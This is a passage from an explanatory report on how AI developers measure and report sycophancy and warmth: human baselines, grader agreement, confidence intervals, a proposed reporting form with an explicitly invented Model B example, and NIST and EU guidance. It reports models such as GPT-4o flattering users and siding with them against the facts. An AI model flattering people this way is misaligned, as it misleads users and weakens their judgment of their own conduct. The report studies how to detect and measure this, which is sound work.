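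Posts selected in this way can also make plain disagreement with the community look like sycophancy, because a model can only disagree by siding with the poster. *Social Sycophancy* also included 2,000 posts where the community had cleared the poster. When Cheng and colleagues forced GPT-4o to give a one-word verdict, it cleared 52% of the posters the community had blamed but blamed only 5% of those the community had cleared, so its errors clearly favored the user. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the opposite pattern. It cleared 18% of the blamed posters and blamed 47% of the cleared ones, so its low sycophancy rate partly reflects a general tendency to blame posters.

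### What people notice when they judge the answers

The *Science* article also includes three experiments with 2,405 participants, which show why users' satisfaction is a poor test of sycophancy. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot. Compared with the disapproving chatbot, the sycophantic one made people feel 1.03 points more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26) and 0.49 points less willing to make amends (0.22 to 0.75). Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. According to the preprint, 7% of people who used the sycophantic chatbot in the chat experiment spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who used the other. People who are being flattered may be poor judges of sycophancy, so a developer needs judges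 who have no stake in the conversation.

Researchers have often skipped human judges altogether. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, sort existing tests into five main approaches:

- giving the user a persona, such as a political identity, and checking whether the answer shifts to suit it
- asking "Are you sure?" and checking whether the model drops a correct answer
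- putting misleading keywords into the question
- pairing an image with a false description of it
- having a second language model label the replies.

In the work Batzner and colleagues reviewed, no study measured whether people perceive a model's replies as sycophantic. One paper used crowdworkers, but only to rate the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues argue that this gap is serious because sycophancy means behavior intended to win human approval. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" might be unreliable rather than sycophantic, and one that adapts to a persona might be personalizing its help.

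They recommend that researchers agree on what AI sycophancy means, measure human perception before claiming to have found it, and use a narrower term such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" if they haven't measured perception. Developers would lose nothing by following the last recommendation. But perception can't settle every case, because people in the chat experiment seem to have missed deliberate flattery. If a model tells a user that a wrong answer is right, a fact-check is better evidence than the user's impression.

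The papers in their comparison table date from 2022 to 2024, and later studies have partly filled the gap. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire refined over three studies in which people rated conversations with language models. Models set up to be sycophantic scored higher than those set up not to be, overall and on each of the scale's three facets.

Others have measured how well people agree with one another. In ELEPHANT, three experts labeled 450 answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was at least 0.70 for each habit, and GPT-4o's agreement with their majority label was at least 0.65. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports similar agreement on 140 pairs of posts and replies, with figures above 0.70 among three experts and above 0.75 between their majority label and the grading model. These experts judged whether a reply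 took the user's side, which is easier than judging whether praise is excessive.

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), two research assistants rated flattery and agreement in 160 conversations on a scale from 1 to 9. Their ratings correlated with Claude Sonnet 4's at least as well as with each other's. Developers should publish both how well their grader agrees with people and how well people agree with each other, because a grader that agrees only moderately with people may agree with them as well as another person would.

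### Building a usable human baseline

A developer first has to decide whose role the assistant is filling. Doctors are a sensible comparison for medical questions, and friends or counselors for relationship problems. Several people should answer each prompt, since a single top-voted answer doesn't show how much people differ. They need to get the same input as the model, including any earlier turns, and to write their answers without a chatbot's help.

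The people who grade the answers shouldn't know which ones are human. In one of the *Science* experiments, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people AI-written replies and told some of them that a person had written the text. That label raised ratings of quality by 0.64 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.99) and of moral trust by 1.09 points (0.71 to 1.47). Removing the label may not be enough, because models' writing has recognizable patterns. *Social Sycophancy* found "might help" in 37% of GPT-4o's answers, far more often than people use such phrases. A developer could make the answers harder to tell apart by asking people and models for similar length and format. Rewriting the answers afterwards might also remove the flattery being measured.

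Agreement between graders needs a correction for chance, especially when sycophancy is rare. The usual measure is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders each flag 5% of answers and agree on 95% of all answers, κ is only 0.47, because they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Each grader confirms just half of the other's flags. Kappa also depends on how common sycophancy is in the sample. Two graders who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, reach 0.64 if half the answers are sycophantic but only 0.25 if 5% are. Researchers often check agreement on samples balanced between the two labels, as in *Social Sycophancy*, so their figures may be too high for a trait that appears in 5% of answers.

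The human rate also needs a confidence interval. If people flatter in 16 of 200 answers, their rate is 8%, with a Wilson interval from 5.0% to 12.6%. That range includes gpt-5-main's 5.2%, so the developer couldn't claim that its model flatters less than people. Detecting a difference between 8% and 5.2% with 80% power takes about 1,230 answers from people and as many from the model. If each person writes ten answers and the correlation between them is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and 200 answers give only about as much information as 71 independent ones.

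Human answers are expensive to collect, but a developer can reuse them with every new model as long as the prompts stay the same. If the developer changes the grading model, it should have the new one grade the human answers again. If the human rate rises from 8% to 12% on the same text, the new grader is stricter than the old one.

### Warmth out of 10

Character scores are harder to interpret than rates. A sycophancy rate of 5% means that one reply in twenty was sycophantic. But if a model scores 6 out of 10 for warmth, readers can't tell whether a good nurse would score 4 or 9, or whether the grader ever gives a 10. Anthropic gives no human score with its character metrics for Opus 4.8, so readers can compare the warmth of different models but can't judge whether any of them is warm by human standards.

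A strong correlation between a grader's ratings and human ratings doesn't solve this. The correlations in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* show that conversations people rate highly tend to get high ratings from the model too. A grader that always rated two points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

A developer could supply the missing anchor by having people play the assistant in some of the scenarios and grading their transcripts along with the model's. The model's score could then be expressed in units of the spread between people:

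distance from people = (model's average − people's average) ÷ standard deviation among people

If people averaged 6.1 for warmth with a standard deviation of 1.4, a model that scored 6.8 would be half a standard deviation warmer than the average person. This comparison would work for conversations about a breakup or a business plan, but it would be much harder to make for the parts of Anthropic's audit where the model works through long technical tasks.

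Sample replies are a reference point that is easier to provide. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) uses replies written at five levels of validation, up to "hyper-sycophantic". Four language models rated the replies, and the scores rose steadily with the level. If a developer published such replies with their grades, readers could see what kind of reply gets a 3 or a 7, but they still wouldn't know which replies a person would be likely to write.

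### Whether people are the right standard

One objection to this comparison is that an assistant should flatter less than people do. A friend who offers too much comfort affects one person and has to face the consequences, whereas a chatbot may give the same comfort to millions. Cheng and colleagues point out that a friend who advises on a quarrel also has to consider everyone else involved. On this view, matching the human rate would not be good enough, and a developer could use it as an excuse to stop reducing the assistant's rate.

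The human rate can also be too low. Only 22% of the top-voted Reddit answers offered any reassurance, and people who are grieving may need it more often than that. In that case, a model that matched Reddit would be too cold.

Both objections can be answered by treating the human rate as a point of comparison rather than a target. The 2025 preprint states that it aims to describe how common the behavior is, not to define ideal behavior. A developer might aim for half the human rate when responding to bad business plans and well above it when offering condolences, but it needs to know the human rate to set either goal. For some behavior, such as telling a user that a dangerous dose of a drug is safe, the target is zero regardless of the human rate.

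Researchers sometimes treat the human rate as a target as well as a baseline. *ELEPHANT* notes with its main results table that scores closer to 0, the human rate, are better. Gemini was 21 points less likely than people to accept the framing of posters who were in the wrong, which counts against it under that rule. A reader who wants an assistant to challenge people more than Reddit users do would consider this the best result in the row.

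## What a complete report of a trait rate contains

The figures needed for all these checks could fit on one page. Kaur's template for red-team results has fields for many of them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public record of test results that has fields for others. Neither was designed for sycophancy or warmth, so a form for traits has to drop some of their fields and add a few.

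### Kaur's template for clean results

Kaur designed the template for cases where red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, find nothing harmful. The developer fills in 22 fields for each category of harm. Several of these fields apply unchanged to traits, including the unit counted, the exact numbers of trials and positive cases, the number of replies per prompt, the correlation between related results, and the smallest difference the test was meant to detect, which the developer has to set before running the test.

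Other fields only make sense when a test finds no cases. Kaur asks how far such a result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, such as a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%. Finding no harmful replies to 138 prompts would shift the odds by a factor of 2 toward the lower rate. A factor of 10 requires 458 prompts, and a factor of 100 requires 915. The shift a developer needs depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. A trait form can leave these fields out, because sycophancy tests usually find some cases and are used to check whether there are fewer than before.

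Kaur asks developers to try their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, because failing to find the capability in a new model means little if the procedure would also miss it in the known one. Developers could adapt this check for sycophancy by including a model they know to be sycophantic. OpenAI, for example, may still have the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, and a sycophancy test on which that version did well would be a poor test.

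Kaur also has the developer state the strongest claim that the sample supports. This may be the most useful field for readers, since many will never do the calculations.

The template has no field for the grading model's accuracy, an earlier model's rate or a human rate. It requires only the name of the harm and the threat it represents. A name isn't enough for sycophancy, because experts disagree about which behaviors count as sycophantic.

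### Evaluation Cards

Readers find scores for the same model on leaderboards, in model cards and on company blogs, and often can't tell whether the scores are comparable. Reuel and colleagues address this problem with Evaluation Cards, which combine descriptions of tests, records of test runs and information about models. Software fills in most of the 28 fields from existing sources, because developers have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand.

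The team applied this to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, usually the limit on reply length or the temperature. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained about 17% of them. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had scored the same model on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Some of these differences may come from tests being mismatched, since the software identified only about 77% of test names correctly in a check.

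The median test has only 10.7% of its fields filled, mostly because many descriptions are missing from the project's own collection. The project has automatically generated descriptions for 211 of its 635 tests. Among the tests reported for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the others were 11% complete.

The main weakness of Evaluation Cards for reporting traits is that confidence intervals are optional and the comparison of scores ignores sampling error. The software flags two scores for the same model if they differ by more than 5% of the scale. One organization could report a sycophancy rate of 1% and another 5% without triggering the flag. But if a model's true rate is 10%, two tests with 50 prompts each would trigger it about 40% of the time by chance. A form for reporting traits should require a confidence interval.

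Evaluation Cards also work best for public tests that several organizations run. Developers often keep their sycophancy tests private, so nobody else has a score to compare and the developer has to supply the comparison.

### The form

| Item | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Trait | The definition given to the grading model, with borderline examples |
| Test version | Version number, date, exact model version, system prompt and settings |
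| Prompts | How many, who chose them and why, and which ones are related |
| Unit | Whether the rate counts replies, conversations or prompts, and how many replies each prompt got |
| Positive cases | The exact number, in the same unit |
| Interval | The 95% interval, the method, and whether it applies to these prompts only or to similar ones too |
| Repeated runs | The result of each run |
| Grading model | Its name, and its sensitivity and specificity on each tested model, judged against people |
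| Earlier model | The same figures on the same test version, and an interval for the difference |
| Smallest detectable difference | The figure calculated before the test, with its power |
| People | Their rate on the same prompts, who they were, and how many took part |
| Known flatterer | The rate for a model that should do badly |
| Changes | What is different from the last card, and both models' results on the old version |
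| Claim | What the numbers above support, in a sentence or two |

For a trait score, such as warmth out of 10, the developer would report the distribution of grades instead of the number of positive cases, along with the lowest score the scale allows. A developer that hasn't measured something can write "not measured", which is more informative than leaving the item out.

### An invented model

Suppose a developer releases Model B to replace Model A and fills in the form. All the figures are invented.

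| Item | Model B |
|---|---|
| Trait | Praise, agreement or reassurance that the facts or the user's interests don't justify. Politeness alone doesn't count. |
| Test version | 2.0, run in March with the chat product's system prompt and default settings |
| Prompts | 600 unrelated requests for advice or feedback, which staff wrote to invite sycophancy |
| Unit | Replies, 3 per prompt, 1,800 in all |
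| Positive cases | 162 replies (9.0%), spread over 94 prompts |
| Interval | 7.1% to 10.9% for similar prompts, from the usual formula with a design effect of 2 |
| Repeated runs | 52, 57 and 53 sycophantic replies to the 600 prompts |
| Grading model | Sensitivity 80% and specificity 98% on both models, from 500 replies per model that people also labeled |
| Earlier model | Model A: 216 of 1,800 (12.0%, interval 9.9% to 14.1%). Difference: 3.0 points, interval 0.8 to 5.2, paired by prompt with a correlation of 0.4 |
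| Smallest detectable difference | 3.1 points, with 80% power |
| People | 18 of 300 answers (6.0%, interval 3.8% to 9.3%), from 300 people who each answered a different prompt |
| Known flatterer | Model A with instructions to flatter: 342 of 600 replies (57%) |
| Changes | New prompts and a new grading model. On version 1, with 400 prompts and one reply each: Model A 60 (15.0%), Model B 46 (11.5%) |

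The last card reported 15.0% for Model A, and the new one reports 9.0% for Model B. The drop would make an attractive headline for the developer, but the form doesn't support it.

| Headline the developer might prefer | Claim that the numbers support |
|---|---|
| "Model B is 40% less sycophantic." | "On prompts written to invite sycophancy, 9.0% of Model B's replies were sycophantic, compared with 12.0% of Model A's. The fall of 3.0 percentage points has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 5.2. We have not measured the change in ordinary conversations." |

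The headline compares results from two versions of the test. On version 2.0, the relative fall is 25%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 39%, so even the upper end is just below 40%. On version 1, the relative fall is 23%. That result is inconclusive by itself (3.5 ± 4.7 points), but it suggests the choice of version doesn't matter much here.

The design effect of 2 reflects a correlation of 0.5 between the three replies to each prompt. If the developer had ignored this correlation, the reported interval would have been 7.7% to 10.3%, which is too narrow.

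The grading model missed a fifth of the sycophantic replies from both Model A and Model B. Among the 500 labeled replies from each, people found 65 sycophantic ones from Model A and 45 from Model B. The grader caught 52 of the 65 and 36 of the 45, and wrongly flagged 8 other replies from Model A and 9 from Model B. Its rates in the sample were therefore 12.0% for Model A and 9.0% for Model B, while the human labels gave 13.0% and 9.0%. Grading errors are unlikely to have created the improvement, although 45 replies are too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity on Model B precisely, and it could be anywhere from 66% to 89%.

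The developer also can't tell whether Model B flatters much more than people do or about as much, because the model's rate is 3.0 points higher than the human rate, give or take 3.3. Collecting more human answers would help settle this.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Developers have good reason not to publish their prompts, since later models may train on them. They can still report sample sizes, counts and intervals, the items readers most often lack, without revealing the prompts. Definitions and borderline examples reveal something about the prompts, so a developer could publish examples that it left out of the test.

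But readers can't judge prompts that they can't see. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep private sets of prompts and control access to them. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has started a similar program that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will begin with models that handle images as well as text, so it won't provide a sycophancy test soon.

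A very large improvement can be convincing without an interval, but only if the sample is known to be large enough. A fall from 20% to 5% is convincing with 400 prompts per model, where it means 80 sycophantic replies against 20. With 20 prompts per model, it means 4 against 1. If chance alone had divided those five replies between the models, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time. Readers therefore need the sample size to judge whether an interval is unnecessary, and a developer that has the counts can calculate one in seconds.

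The objection that intervals create false confidence is harder to answer. An interval of 7.1% to 10.9% looks scientific, but it applies only to prompts like those in the test. If real users write quite different messages, the rate they encounter could be far outside that range, and testing more prompts of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Kaur measured this mismatch for harmful requests by comparing two well-known sets of test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real messages. Some gap is expected because most people don't ask chatbots for harmful things, and Kaur notes that the prompts might still resemble real attacks. Test prompts that ask for feedback on a poem or a business plan are probably closer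 to ordinary use, but a developer should check this instead of assuming it. That is why the form has a separate item for how the developer chose the prompts, and why the claim for Model B mentions ordinary conversations. The report should still include the interval, because omitting it wouldn't make the prompts more representative.

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next, which a single run can't, but their cost is a fair objection. The three runs of Model B narrow its interval only slightly, from about 6.7–11.3% with one run to 7.1–10.9%, while spending the same money on 1,800 different prompts would have given 7.7–10.3%. A cheaper plan would be to run all 600 prompts once and repeat 200 of them twice more, which takes 1,000 replies per model instead of 1,800. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation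 of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends several trials per question, balanced against the budget, and a small trial run first. It also says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

Checking the grader takes more human time, since people have to read 1,000 replies for the two models. A developer that can't do this for every release could label fewer replies and report the wider uncertainty.

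A complete form could also make a weak test look good. Reuel and colleagues don't award grades or set pass marks because, they warn, developers may treat complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous test. A developer could likewise fill in every line of a trait form for a test that catches only the crudest flattery. Running the test on a model known to flatter wouldn't expose this weakness if that model's flattery were crude too. Readers would have to look at the definition and the borderline examples, and they will always have to judge for themselves whether the test measures the right thing.

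### Whether official guidance covers traits

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes one of the draft's three parts as covering the analysis and reporting of results. The draft may well apply to some trait rates, since a sycophancy test with fixed prompts and an automatic grader could count as an automated benchmark. Its practices are voluntary, and the public could comment on them until March 31.

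NIST's February companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger pool of similar questions. The estimate for the larger pool needs a wider interval, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the pool.

For Model B, the interval for the 600 prompts alone would be about 8.1% to 9.9%, half as wide as the one in the form. Both intervals are correct, but readers can't tell which one a developer means if it prints only "95% interval". NIST urges evaluators to define the measure they use and disclose their assumptions. It demonstrated its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, not on traits, but the distinction between the two intervals applies to any average over prompts.

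The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to describing a complete report. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends intervals or standard errors, version numbers for tests, and a calculation of how many questions a test needs. It also tells evaluators to check grading models against people on a representative sample and to consider human baselines. But it wrote the guide mainly for tests of what models can do, and excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and so include measurements of sycophancy rates. The guide also leaves out the interpretation of results and is written for outside evaluators rather than developers, though the Network may cover the excluded areas later.

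The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a broader requirement. According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the test is sound in itself), external validity (its results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). A sycophancy rate published without a sample size, test version or named grader would be unlikely to meet that standard. But the chapter is about severe, large-scale risks, so the requirement presumably applies to a sycophancy test only if the developer uses it to assess one of those risks. It probably doesn't apply to a warmth score in a section on character.

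Developers could still apply the Network's advice to trait tests, since sample sizes, version numbers and checks on the grader are as relevant to a test of sycophancy as to a test of chemistry knowledge.
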